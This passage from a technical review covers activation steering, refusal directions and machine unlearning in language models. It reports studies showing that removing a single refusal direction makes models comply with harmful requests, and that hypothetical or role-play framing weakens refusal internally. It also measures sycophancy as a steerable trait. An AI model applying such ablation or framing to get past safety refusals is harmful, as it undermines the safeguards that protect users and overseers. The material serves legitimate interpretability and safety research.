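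To prevent this, they write the part of the activation in the span of the trait vectors as a weighted sum of those vectors, change the weights, and rebuild the activation. In the example, the filters f and g return the weights a = 1 and b = 0.5. Setting a to −1 subtracts 2u and leaves b at 0.5. Each weight can be changed without affecting the other, even though u and v still have a cosine of 0.6. The method uses filters to measure traits and patterns to change them, whereas Gram–Schmidt changes the patterns themselves.

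Ogasawara and colleagues tested it on pairs of overlapping traits in Llama 2 7B. They measured how far they could move one trait while also steering the other up or down, so higher numbers mean more control. The first two rows use the model's preference between two answers, and the last two use a judge's scores for free text from 0 to 10:

| Measure | Other trait | Ordinary addition | Parameterised | Parameterised, new coordinates |
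|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of answer | Down | 1.55 | 3.22 | 3.22 |
| | Up | 1.79 | 3.04 | 3.51 |
| Free text | Down | 1.95 | 0.09 | 2.24 |
| | Up | 2.79 | 0.16 | 3.29 |

For answer choices, most of the gain came from parameterised steering and little from the new coordinates. For free text, parameterised steering barely worked without the new coordinates, and with them it was only 15–18% better than ordinary addition. So the new coordinates mainly fix a problem that parameterised steering creates. On Qwen3-8B, the full method gave more control than ordinary addition when the other trait was steered down (0.69 compared with 0.54) but less when it was steered up (0.38 compared with 0.62).

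### Warmth without sycophancy

The therapy chatbot is a harder case. To estimate a warmth vector, Ogasawara and colleagues used language models to write very warm and very cold versions of the same answers. The versions were supposed to contain the same facts and the same amount of agreement with the user. The researchers then measured how often the steered model preferred the sycophantic or the warm answer:

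| Steering | Sycophantic answers | Warm answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 61.5% |
| Less sycophancy | 46.0% | 26.5% |
| More warmth | 84.5% | 66.0% |
| Both, ordinary addition | 51.5% | 30.0% |
| Both, parameterised with new coordinates | 51.5% | 43.0% |

The new coordinates recovered some of the warmth lost by reducing sycophancy, but the model was still much less warm than without steering. Adding warmth, however, hardly changed sycophancy. Cosine similarity can't explain this difference because it is the same in both directions.

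An additive version of the method did almost as well, with 42.0% warm answers. Adding a fixed amount to one of the new coordinates is the same as adding the original vector, so the improvement must have another cause, such as a difference in steering strength.

The data may be part of the problem, because changing coordinates can't separate features that occur together in the training examples. Almost none of the examples had activations in the region for warm but non-sycophantic answers, even in the new coordinates. Answer length also still predicted whether an answer was warm or cold, so the warmth vector may partly represent length.

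### Do the results conflict?

The studies mostly don't contradict each other, because they measure different things. Bhandari and colleagues steered one trait and looked for changes in the other four. Hoppe and colleagues and Ghasemi and colleagues mainly steered several traits and checked whether those traits changed as intended. A method can do well on the second test and badly on the first. For example, an extraversion vector that also raises agreeableness will look successful when the goal is to raise both traits.

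The methods with large reported gains do much more than change the angles between vectors: they also fit new probes, choose different layers, rotate activations or adjust the strength for each token. In the comparisons that come closest to isolating orthogonalisation, the benefit was usually small. Side effects were slightly lower for the Big Five, the perpendicular rotations gave almost no gain, and the choice of answers improved modestly on average. The exceptions are free text with parameterised steering, where overlap made the method almost useless, and the correction by Pan and colleagues, whose largest gain came mostly from suppressing other values.

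Even vectors that are nearly orthogonal from the start can interact. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen took their three vectors from a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that splits activations into many directions, only a few of which are active at a time. In Qwen3-1.7B, subtracting any one of the three left the model's recipes and repair instructions intact, but subtracting all three replaced much of the content with placeholder text. The total size of the change doesn't explain this, because random vectors that distorted the activations by the same amount produced placeholder text in only 6 of 2,400 responses, compared with 7 of 72 for the three vectors together. Later layers may be able to use any of the three directions for the same purpose, which would explain why the damage appears only when all of them are suppressed.

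## Orthogonal directions that still affect each other: the case of refusal

In the Big Five experiments, steering one trait still changed the others after the researchers made the five vectors orthogonal, possibly because orthogonality describes a single layer, while a model's behaviour also depends on the layers after it. Refusal is a well-studied example. Researchers have found several orthogonal directions in the same model that all affect whether it declines a request.

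### How later layers create dependence

Suppose an activation has two coordinates, x and y, each representing one concept. The concept directions are then (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are orthogonal. The next layer contains a unit that multiplies the coordinates and adds the result to the first one:

x′ = x + xy.

If x = 1 and y = 1, then x′ = 2. Projecting out the second direction sets y to 0 and leaves x at 1, as orthogonality guarantees, but x′ falls to 1, so removing one concept halves the other's value in the next layer. If y had been −1 instead, removing it would have raised x′ from 0 to 1.

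In the earlier example of French and English texts, a layer added half of the language coordinate to the gender coordinate, so a given change in language always had the same effect on gender. When a layer multiplies two coordinates instead, the size and even the sign of the effect depend on the text, so we can't cancel it by adjusting the two directions.

Language models contain many units of this kind. Llama and Gemma models, for example, multiply pairs of readings from the same activation, after passing one reading in each pair through a nonlinear function. A simpler unit, max(0, x + y − 1), equals the product xy when both coordinates are 0 or 1. Rescaling activations to a standard length also makes orthogonal directions affect each other. In the earlier steering example, it weakened an orthogonal concept.

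### The single-direction claim

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each, they found a direction whose removal made the model refuse far fewer harmful requests. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for instance, declined to list the physical benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous".

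These experiments show that the direction controls refusal, but not that it is the only one that does. Suppose a model refuses whenever the product xy is large. Removing either x or y then stops the refusals, so someone who tested only x might conclude that refusal depends on x alone.

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger and colleagues looked for further refusal directions in Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models. In every model, they found *concept cones* with up to five dimensions whose directions affected refusal. A concept cone consists of all the weighted sums of a few orthogonal directions, without negative weights. The effect on refusal became less reliable as they added dimensions, especially in smaller models. They suggest that larger models have room for more such directions because their activations have more dimensions (5,120 in the largest Qwen model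 they tested and 1,536 in the smallest).

A cone with two orthogonal edges contains pairs of directions at every angle from 0 to 90 degrees. If every direction in the cone affects refusal, we can't tell from the angle between two of them whether they control different behaviours.

### Removing one direction weakens the other

Wollschläger and colleagues then tested whether orthogonal refusal directions are independent. Removing one such direction at a given layer doesn't change the activation's inner product with the other at that layer, but later layers could still link the two. They took the original kind of refusal direction and a second one that they required to be orthogonal to it. They ran the model on 128 harmful instructions and measured the cosine between each direction and the last token's activation at every layer, first with no intervention and then while removing the other direction.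 Removing either direction lowered the other's cosine in later layers.

A change in length can't explain this result. Removing a component shortens an activation, which raises its cosine with directions orthogonal to that component. For example, removing the second coordinate of (3, 4) raises the cosine with the first axis from 0.6 to 1. The measured cosines fell, so removing the component must have changed what the later layers computed.

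### Representational independence

This result led Wollschläger and colleagues to propose a stricter condition than orthogonality. Let c(λ) be the cosine between a direction λ and the activation at some layer. Let c(λ | −μ) be the same cosine when we remove another direction, μ, at that layer and all earlier ones. The two directions are *representationally independent* over a set of layers if, at every layer in the set,

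c(λ) = c(λ | −μ) and c(μ) = c(μ | −λ).

Removing one direction must not change how strongly the activations express the other. This condition accounts for everything the intervening layers do, including nonlinear steps such as products.

In Gemma 2 2B, they found a refusal direction that was nearly independent of the original one. They then searched for more, requiring each new direction to be independent of the original and of all those already found. Several directions met this requirement and affected refusal more than random vectors did. Their combined effect was larger than their separate effects, which suggests they work through partly different mechanisms.

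Directions found later in the search had weaker effects. This may be because the model has only a few independent refusal mechanisms, or because each added requirement makes the search harder. Wollschläger and colleagues also fitted every direction to the same target responses, which they say may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

Representational independence is closer to functional independence than orthogonality is, but it doesn't guarantee functional independence. Suppose the unit in the first example adds the product xy to a third coordinate, z, instead of to x. Removing either x or y then leaves the other unchanged in every layer, so the two directions are representationally independent, apart from changes in length. But removing either one also sets the product to 0, so if z controls the model's behaviour, the effect of x depends entirely on y.

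The condition has other limits:

- It covers removing a direction but not adding one.
- It compares only the chosen directions. Two refusal directions could be independent of each other and both affect truthfulness.
- It uses cosines, which depend on the length of the whole activation. If an activation has a cosine of 0.2 with μ, removing μ immediately raises the cosine with any orthogonal direction by 2%. Exact equality is therefore too strict even for a model whose layers never mix the two.
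- Wollschläger and colleagues enforced it approximately, and only in the first 90% of layers, because applying it near the output restricted the model's responses too much.

### Orthogonal safety directions in Llama

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, show how directions that are orthogonal at one layer can contribute to the same direction at a later layer. They gave a Llama model with 8 billion parameters extra safety training and split the resulting change in its activations into orthogonal directions, ordered by size. In later layers, the largest, or *dominant*, direction predicted well whether the model would refuse. Some smaller directions responded to how a request was framed.

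They also estimated how much several directions at layer 14 contributed to the dominant direction at layer 25:

| Direction at layer 14 | Words that activate it most | Contribution at layer 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Dominant | "divisive", "ideologies" | 0.517 |
| Hypothetical framing | "Imagine", "fictional" | −0.108 |
| Role-play | Parts of "ChatGPT" | 0.094 |

The negative number means that hypothetical framing weakened the dominant direction. These figures come from tracing a result back through the network, so alone they are only indirect evidence of cause and effect. But Pan, Liu and colleagues also removed most of the smaller directions without touching the dominant one. This shifted the activations along the dominant direction and made refusals less frequent, so the smaller directions influence the dominant one.

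Singular value decomposition, the method used to find these directions, returns orthogonal directions for any data, so their orthogonality is not a finding about the model. A single direction may therefore combine several concepts, and two concepts with overlapping directions would appear as orthogonal mixtures of both.

The extracted directions all had cosines near zero with a trained refusal probe, yet the best of the first 100 at each layer predicted refusal almost as accurately as the probe did. Choosing the best of 100 makes chance matches more likely, but the same selection failed to predict refusal when the directions didn't come from the change in activations. So several directions carry information about refusal, and a direction can be relevant even if its cosine with a good probe is small.

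### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also refuse requests for reasons other than safety, for example because a question is incomplete or asks for something they can't do. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared the directions for eleven kinds of refusal. The lowest cosine similarity was −0.06, between refusing harmless requests that look unsafe and refusing incomplete ones. The highest was 0.92, between refusing to write hate speech and refusing to help with crimes.

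The angles seem to reflect meaning as well as differences between datasets. One dataset supplied a safety category and four others, such as incomplete and unsupported requests. The direction for its safety category had cosine similarities of 0.55–0.72 with the directions for those four, but 0.81–0.89 with the directions for safety categories from another dataset.

Despite these angles, steering with any of the eleven directions had a similar effect on how often the model refused. Joad and colleagues used 200 prompts, half harmful and half harmless, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of each group. With strong steering in Gemma 2 9B, every direction raised the refusal rate to at least 98% for harmful prompts and 88% for harmless ones. The directions differed mainly in how the refusals were worded. The direction for questions that treat the model as a person made the model remind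 users that it isn't human, while the direction for incomplete requests made it briefly express confusion.

This agreement is less impressive than it looks, because refusal rates close to 100% can hide differences in strength. Most of the non-safety directions needed stronger steering than the safety ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, the direction for incomplete requests raised refusal rates only to 65–70%, compared with at least 85% for the other ten. Removing directions also revealed differences that adding them had not. In Gemma, removing a non-safety direction generally left more refusals than removing a safety one.

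Joad and colleagues attribute the similar effects to shared features. They used sparse autoencoders to split Gemma's activations at each of three layers into 16,384 features. For each layer, they listed the 1,000 features that best distinguished each kind of refusal from ordinary compliance. Between 421 and 591 features appeared on all eleven lists, depending on the layer.

Orthogonal directions can share features in this way. In the two-concept example, u + v and u − v had the same effect on truth but opposite effects on formality. For refusal, the shared part would make the model refuse, and the rest would affect the wording.

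The 2024 claim therefore holds up better for control than for representation, since one direction can be enough to change whether a model refuses even if the model represents refusal along many directions. The question isn't settled, and *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) still describes the single-direction account as contested.

### Harmfulness and refusal

A model has to detect that a request is harmful before it can refuse it for that reason. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that models represent harmfulness and refusal along different directions. Activations at the last token of the user's instruction grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful. A few fixed tokens follow every instruction, and activations at the last of these grouped by whether the model would refuse.

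Zhao and colleagues report a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 2, or an angle of about 84 degrees. Yet adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests.

To distinguish the two directions, they followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The two directions thus had the same effect on refusal but different effects on the answer about harm.

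This is good evidence that the directions have different functions, but weaker evidence that the refusal direction leaves the model's assessment of harm unchanged, because "No" is also a typical way to refuse. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, adding the refusal direction to a request about making a bomb changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No". The direction probably made refusal words more likely whatever the question, rather than making the model represent bombs as harmless.

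The results also suggest that the influence runs mainly one way, from harmfulness to refusal. This makes sense because the harmfulness signal appears at an earlier token than the refusal signal, and information passes only from earlier tokens to later ones. Two directions can therefore be almost orthogonal even when one concept is a cause of the other.

As with the tone vectors, the angle between the harmfulness and refusal directions depends on the layer. *HARC* (2026) measured the cosine between them at different depths and found that in Llama 3.1 8B they differ most in late layers.

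Zhao and colleagues also found that harmfulness directions vary between types of risk, while refusal directions are more consistent. Joad and colleagues found eleven different directions, but many of those concern refusals unrelated to safety. The directions for their four categories of unsafe requests, which came from a single dataset, had pairwise cosines between 0.73 and 0.92.

### The fall in TruthfulQA scores

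Removing a refusal direction also lowers scores on TruthfulQA, even though that test measures whether models avoid repeating common misconceptions, not whether they refuse. Arditi and colleagues found that scores fell in all 13 models, by 1.0 to 5.9 percentage points. Scores on other tests fell by less than one point on average, with exceptions such as a 6.3-point drop in mathematics for Qwen 7B.

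Wollschläger and colleagues found the same side effect in newer models. They compared the original kind of refusal direction with one that they had optimised partly to preserve the model's responses to harmless requests:

| Model | Unmodified | Original direction removed | Optimised direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 55.8 | 47.8 | 51.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 61.1 | 52.8 | 56.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.8 | 48.7 | 51.0 |
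| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 46.5 | 42.9 | 44.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 57.2 | 54.2 | 54.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 63.1 | 58.7 | 60.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 70.8 | 63.3 | 67.9 |

The 8.3-point loss in Gemma 2 9B is unintended damage that most standard tests would not detect. The model's scores on general knowledge, science questions and mathematics changed by at most 1.3 points.

One possible explanation is that the refusal and truth directions overlap. If their cosine similarity is c, projecting out the refusal direction reduces the truth concept's contribution, measured along the truth direction, by a fraction c². This is 1% for a cosine of 0.1, 9% for 0.3 and 36% for 0.6. The direct loss would be small unless the overlap were large, though later layers could amplify it.

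*The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (Mahmoud, Khalil et al., 2025) offers some evidence that truthfulness and refusal share parts of a model. Attention heads move information between tokens, and in Llama 3 8B, many of the heads that contributed to false answers also contributed to refusals. Steering the model towards truthfulness raised its TruthfulQA accuracy from 14.4% to as much as 26.1%, but also made it refuse fewer harmful requests.

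This doesn't readily explain the fall in TruthfulQA scores. If more truthfulness means less refusal simply because the two directions overlap, their cosine should be negative, and less refusal should also mean more truthfulness. But removing the refusal direction lowered the scores. The two results could still be compatible if activations on TruthfulQA questions already pointed away from refusal, since removing the direction would then move them towards refusal. The strong steering may also have caused damage of its own by pushing activations out of their normal range. That might explain why refusals barely changed at low strengths and dropped sharply only at higher ones.

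Arditi and colleagues point instead to TruthfulQA's questions about conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to topics that models learn to refuse. One asks why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, and the unmodified Llama 3 8B corrected the premise. If safety training teaches models both to refuse and to challenge dubious claims, removing the refusal direction could weaken both, even if the model's general representation of truth stays intact.

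A third possible cause is that the original direction was contaminated, like the steering vectors that picked up the topic of their training examples. The optimised direction still controlled refusal but reduced the average loss from 5.6 points to 3.1, so a large part of the damage came from components of the original direction that weren't needed to change refusal.

The remaining loss could come from either overlap or subject matter. TruthfulQA scores for each category would help distinguish the two. If subject matter is responsible, the losses should be concentrated in categories such as conspiracies and stereotypes, while a general overlap with truth should also lower scores on questions unrelated to sensitive topics.

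## Unlearning: removing knowledge that shares structure with what should stay

Projection and steering change a model's activations while it runs. Unlearning changes the weights so that the model loses what it learned from a forget set but behaves as before on a retain set. For privacy, such as deleting one person's data, the ideal result is the model you would get by training on the retain set alone. Retraining a large model for every deletion would take too much compute, so unlearning methods approximate that result. For safety, such as removing knowledge that could help someone build a biological weapon, researchers usually just want the model to fail on questions about it.

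Both goals assume that a change to the weights can affect one body of knowledge and leave another alone. Some methods try to separate the two in the model's activations, and others in the *gradients*, the vectors that describe how a loss changes with each weight. In both cases, inner products determine how much the change damages the knowledge that should stay.

### How forgetting spreads

Linear regression shows the basic effect. The model predicts θ·x for an example x, where θ is a vector of weights, and its loss is half the squared error. The simplest unlearning method, *gradient ascent*, reverses training by changing the weights to increase the loss on a forget example x_f. One step gives

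θ′ = θ + η e x_f,

where η is the step size and e = θ·x_f − y_f is the current error. The prediction for any other example x therefore changes by

θ′·x − θ·x = η e (x_f·x).

For x_f itself, the change is η e (x_f·x_f). If both examples are unit vectors, the ratio of the two changes is the cosine of the angle between the examples. For a forget example u = (1, 0) and a retained example v = (0.6, 0.8), the prediction for v changes 60% as much as the prediction for u. Every further step is also along u, so the ratio stays the same however long unlearning continues.

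We can protect v by removing the step's component along it. This leaves u − 0.6v = (0.64, −0.48), a multiple of the filter f = (1, −0.75). The new step doesn't change the prediction for v, but it has only 64% of the original effect on u. In general, if the cosine between u and v is c, the share that remains is 1 − c², which is only 19% at a cosine of 0.9.

Protecting one example can also harm another. Suppose there is a second retained example, w = (0.6, −0.8), and we scale each step so that the prediction for u changes by 1:

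| Step | Forget example u | Retained example v | Retained example w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, (1, 0) | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Protecting v, (1, −0.75) | 1 | 0 | 1.2 |

Protecting v doubles the damage to w. Because v + w = 1.2u, any step that protects both v and w also leaves the prediction for u unchanged. An example that overlaps moderately with several retained examples can therefore be impossible to forget without damaging at least one of them, even if it is not very similar to any of them.

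### RMU: pushing activations in a random direction

*Representation misdirection for unlearning* (RMU) comes from *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which also introduced a widely used multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. RMU picks a random unit vector r, keeps it fixed, and trains the model to minimise

‖h(x_f) − c·r‖² + α‖h(x_r) − h₀(x_r)‖².

Here h is the activation at a chosen layer, h₀ is the original model's activation at the same layer, and c and α are constants. The first term moves activations for the forget text x_f to a point that carries no useful information for later layers. The second term keeps activations for the retain text x_r close to their original values. RMU updates weights only in the chosen layer and the two before it.

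RMU can affect other concepts even though a random direction r is nearly orthogonal to any given concept direction. The angle of r determines where activations go, but it doesn't determine which texts' activations move. Suppose a layer multiplies its input z by a weight matrix. The smallest change to the matrix that moves the output for a forget input z_f, a unit vector, by δ is δz_fᵀ. This change moves the output for any other input z by (z_f·z)δ, so if z is a unit vector with a cosine of 0.6 to z_f, its output moves 60% as far in the same direction. The second term of the loss has to counteract this, but it only covers the texts in the retain set.

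RMU's results on Zephyr-7B, an open-weight chat model, fit this account. Average accuracy on MMLU fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%, but accuracy on its virology and computer security questions dropped sharply. The retain set was general text from Wikipedia, which provided little information about which parts of biology to keep. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) makes the related criticism that RMU disturbs all features alike, although different kinds of knowledge occupy overlapping subspaces.

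### Making the update orthogonal to the retain gradients

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning*, try to prevent the damage by changing the forgetting update. If a small step changes the weights by Δθ, the loss on a retained example changes by approximately g·Δθ, where g is that example's gradient. To first order, the step therefore leaves the loss on every retained example unchanged exactly when it is orthogonal to all their gradients. Their method, GU, calculates gradients for a small batch of retained examples and removes the component of the forgetting update in the span of those gradients.

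This orthogonality has to hold for the step the optimiser actually takes. The Adam optimiser rescales the gradient separately for each weight. Suppose the retain gradient is (1, 1) and the projected forgetting update is (1, −1), which is orthogonal to it. If Adam halves the second entry, the step becomes (1, −0.5), and its inner product with the retain gradient is 0.5 rather than 0. GU avoids this by replacing the Euclidean inner product with one that accounts for the rescaling.

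Zhou and colleagues added GU to SimNPO, an existing unlearning method. On TOFU, a benchmark about fictitious authors, this improved the same measure by up to 62% on text to be forgotten and up to 31% on text to be retained. The benefit was very small on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, which test hazardous knowledge. Adding GU lowered accuracy there by only a further 0.36%, without harming MMLU scores.

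The guarantee also has gaps. If the forgetting update lies entirely in the span of the retain gradients, nothing remains after the projection. The batch can't represent everything the model should keep, and an example outside it has no more protection than w had in the regression example. And the guarantee covers only the first-order change. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) calculates what is left after projecting out a single retain gradient, which is approximately

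½η² gᵀHg,

where g is now the projected forgetting gradient and H contains the second derivatives of the retain loss.

This second-order term can cause all of the damage. In linear regression, an example's gradient is its error times its input, so an example that the model predicts perfectly has a gradient of zero. Every step is orthogonal to a zero gradient, so the projection removes nothing. If the model predicts v perfectly, a plain step that moves this prediction by 0.6 still raises the loss on v from 0 to 0.18. Language models don't predict text perfectly, so their gradients on individual texts aren't zero, but a small gradient still gives little information about how much a large step will raise the loss.

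### Protecting retained activations

A stronger condition is that the weight change ΔW has no effect on retained activations. If ΔW·z = 0 for an input z, the layer's output for z stays exactly the same, and so does everything that later layers calculate from it. Orthogonality guarantees unchanged behaviour here because the rows of ΔW are orthogonal to the actual inputs we want to protect. The angle between two concept directions doesn't guarantee this, because it involves only a direction that is supposed to represent those inputs.

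*Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) describes earlier methods of this kind for image classifiers. *FG-OrIU* (2026) adds a second restriction by keeping only the part of the update that lies among the features of the data to be forgotten.

For language models, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, insert an extra matrix after selected layers and train only that matrix. Activations from a large body of text vary at least slightly in every direction, so there is rarely an update that leaves the retained outputs exactly unchanged. The researchers therefore collect the retained activations as the columns of a matrix H_R and allow updates only along eigenvectors of H_R H_Rᵀ whose eigenvalues are below a threshold γ. The total change in the retained outputs is then at most √γ times the size of the update.

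A low threshold protects retained text better but leaves fewer directions for forgetting. Wang and colleagues point out that if the forget activations have no component in the permitted directions, no allowed update can change them. The regression example had the same limit, since v and w together left no way to forget u.

### Damage near the forget set

Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, compare unlearned models with retrained ones, example by example. They use *localized collateral forgetting* to mean damage that retraining would not have caused and that is concentrated on examples close to the forget set. They prove three results about simple models:

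- *Gradient ascent in linear regression.* If the model forgets one example, its expected squared error on a retained example exceeds the retrained model's by an amount proportional to (x_f·x)², apart from a term that shrinks as the dataset grows. An example with a cosine of 0.6 therefore suffers 36 times as much damage as one with a cosine of 0.1.
- *Random labels in logistic regression.* Some methods train the model on random labels for the forget examples. Without weight decay, the score of a retained example then changes by a weighted sum of the changes in the forget examples' scores. The weights are those that best reconstruct the retained example from the forget examples. With one forget example and unit vectors, the weight is the cosine.
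- *Random labels plus training on all retained examples.* In the limit of long training and vanishing weight decay, the model agrees with the retrained one on the retained examples. It can still differ on new examples that have a component among the forget examples.

The last result means that a perfect score on the retain set doesn't rule out damage to related examples outside it.

They tested these predictions on image classifiers. When a model had to forget handwritten nines, accuracy fell most for the digits with representations closest to those of nines. In a second experiment, they deleted half of the "couch" images from CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes. The retrained model still recognised 47.4% of the deleted couches because it had learned from the other half:

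| Method | All retained images | Retained couches | Deleted couches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 99.9% | 99.7% | 47.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 98.6% | 66.6% | 68.6% |
| Influence unlearning | 99.6% | 74.6% | 70.6% |
| Random labels | 94.6% | 88.2% | 73.2% |
| Local Teacher Distillation | 99.4% | 97.4% | 53.4% |

After gradient ascent, the model was slightly worse at recognising the couches it should have kept than the ones it should have forgotten. The average over all retained images hardly reflects its poor performance on the retained couches, because they make up only about 0.5% of those images, so a 33-point drop on them lowers the average by less than 0.2 points.

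Dolgova and Stich attribute part of the damage to labels that conflict with what a retrained model would predict. Their method, *Local Teacher Distillation*, trains a small network on the retained images most similar to the deleted ones and uses its predictions as labels for the deleted images. When the retained images were instead selected at random, accuracy on deleted couches fell to 20.0%, far below that of the retrained model. Even with similar images, accuracy on new couch images was 6.6 points lower than after retraining.

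### Training models with different degrees of entanglement

Unlearning does more damage to examples near the forget set, but those examples may be more fragile for other reasons. A more direct test holds the data and the unlearning method fixed and varies how much structure two bodies of knowledge share inside the model. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) ran this test in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, using six language models with 254 million parameters each.

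They trained all six on English Wikipedia. The forget set consisted of biology articles, which made up about 3.7% of the text. Articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment formed an "adjacent" set, and everything else formed the retain set. To separate biology from the rest, they used *selective gradient masking*, which reserves a small part of each layer for biology (one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units). It treats the training text in three ways:

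- Biology articles update only the reserved part.
- For a random 10% of other articles, the model runs with the reserved part switched off, so they update only the rest of the model.
- The remaining 90% of other articles update everything as usual.

The six models were trained normally until the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of training, which used this procedure. Selective gradient masking was originally a way to remove knowledge by deleting the reserved part of the model after training. Wybitul and colleagues instead kept that part and applied ordinary unlearning methods that used no information about how the models had been trained.

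They tested three methods. *Weighted gradient ascent* raises the loss on biology, especially for words the model predicts confidently, while training on the retain set. *Weight divergence regularisation* trains on the retain set while pushing the weights away from their original values. The third was RMU. The table compares the models at the same amount of forgetting, a rise of 0.4 in the loss on biology. Each ratio is the cost in the model without masking divided by the cost in the most disentangled models:

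| Method | Cost on retain set | Cost on adjacent set |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times | About 4 times |
| Weight divergence regularisation | About 1.3 times, with overlapping errors | Same order, with overlapping errors |
| RMU | About 4 times | No clear order |

Under weighted gradient ascent, the models split into two groups, those with at least 60% masking and those with at most 40%, and this split matched the largest jump in measured disentanglement. Under RMU, the model with 20% masking was an exception, doing about as well as the most disentangled ones. RMU also degraded retained knowledge about a hundred times less than weight divergence regularisation did, so its factor of four is a ratio between two very small amounts of degradation. Nothing protected the adjacent set during unlearning, and RMU's effects on it were too small to rank the models.

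The experiment is good evidence that shared structure causes some of the damage in unlearning, but much weaker evidence about orthogonality, because the researchers didn't measure angles between concept directions. For each text, they averaged the final layer's activations over all tokens and scaled the result to length one. They then used three metrics to compare the resulting points from different domains. One is based on the spread within domains relative to the separation between them, and the other two are general measures of the difference between distributions.

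The forget texts and retained texts can be far apart without being orthogonal. Suppose the forget texts are at (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), and the retained texts are at (−0.8, 0.6) and (−0.8, −0.6). The two sets are well separated, but (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.8, −0.6) have an inner product of −1. In linear regression, forgetting one would change the prediction for the other by the same amount in the opposite direction. Now suppose the forget texts are at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the retained texts are at (0, 1) and (0, −1). Every inner product between the two sets is zero, so forgetting one set wouldn't change the predictions for the other. But the sets have the same centre, so a metric based on the distance between centres would score them as completely entangled.

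The masking may also have reduced damage by concentrating biology knowledge in a small set of weights. This *localisation* could make unlearning easier even if the activations overlapped as much as before. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that their training procedure may have changed properties other than entanglement. The results therefore support training models to process dangerous and harmless knowledge separately, but they don't show that making two concept directions orthogonal would have the same benefit.

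### Repairing related knowledge afterwards

Most models that need unlearning already have entangled knowledge, so the remaining option is a more careful update. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning Under Retain-Forget Entanglement*, divide the retained data into adjacent examples, which are closely related to the forget set, and remote ones. In one test, a classifier assigned CIFAR-100 images to 20 broad categories and had to forget aquarium fish. The other four kinds of fish were the adjacent set:

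| Method | Aquarium fish | Other fish | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Gradient ascent | 70.5% | 72.8% | 91.3% |
| SalUn | 3.2% | 52.3% | 86.4% |
| DELETE | 0.0% | 3.6% | 98.4% |
| Cheng and colleagues | 0.0% | 98.2% | 98.4% |

These are accuracies on the training images. DELETE, an earlier unlearning method, destroyed almost all of the model's ability to recognise fish. Its average accuracy over the 99 retained classes was still about 94.5%, because only four of them are adjacent classes. The damage is visible only because Cheng and colleagues reported the adjacent and retained classes separately.

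Their method has two stages. The first raises the loss on the forget set while keeping the loss on remote examples constant, and accepts damage to adjacent ones. The second trains the model on the adjacent examples to repair that damage, making each update orthogonal to the gradients of the forget loss and the remote loss. GU instead applies the projection to the updates that do the forgetting.

Ordinary gradient projection failed in the second stage. The average loss on the forget set stayed constant, as intended, but the model gradually started to recognise aquarium fish again. This can happen because individual losses can change while their average stays the same. Suppose the model misclassifies two forget images, each with a loss of 3. If the losses change to 0.1 and 5.9, the average is still 3, but the model now classifies the first image correctly.

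To prevent this, Cheng and colleagues also penalise changes in the distribution of losses. They sort the losses from before and after the repair and compare the two lists in order, so a change from 3 and 3 to 0.1 and 5.9 incurs a large penalty. Without the penalty, accuracy on the forget set's training images rose to 18.9%. However, the penalty lowered accuracy on new images of other fish from 87.0% to 78.2%.

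The repair was less complete when the two sets were harder to tell apart. In a language model test, the researchers first trained a classifier to label all comments about LGBTQ people as normal, then tried to make it forget this label for the toxic ones. The share of new toxic comments it labeled normal fell from 78.1% to 14.3%, but accuracy on harmless comments about the same group also fell, from 95.5% to 85.9%. Accuracy on other comments hardly changed. On celebrity photographs in which the forget and adjacent sets differed only in age and glasses, accuracy on new adjacent images fell from 89.9% to 75.1%, and the model still classified 25.5% of the new forget images correctly.

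### Choosing which neurons to reset

Another approach is to change only the parts of a model that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set. *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning* (Citalamangalam Kumaran, Parakkal Unni and colleagues, 2026) scores each weight on both sets by the absolute value of the weight times its gradient, then subtracts the retain score from the forget score and sets negative results to zero. It resets the highest-scoring neurons, up to 30% of the model's parameters, to random values and retrains them on the retain set.

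They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes, by deleting a random 5,000 of 40,000 training images. To look for local damage, they selected the 4,575 retained images most similar to the deleted ones. On these, an earlier method that considered only the forget set was 0.31 percentage points less accurate than a retrained model, and the new method was 0.04 points less accurate. These gaps are about 14 images and 2 images, so another random seed might change this difference. The improvement was larger on new images, where the gap fell from 2.58 points to 0.64.

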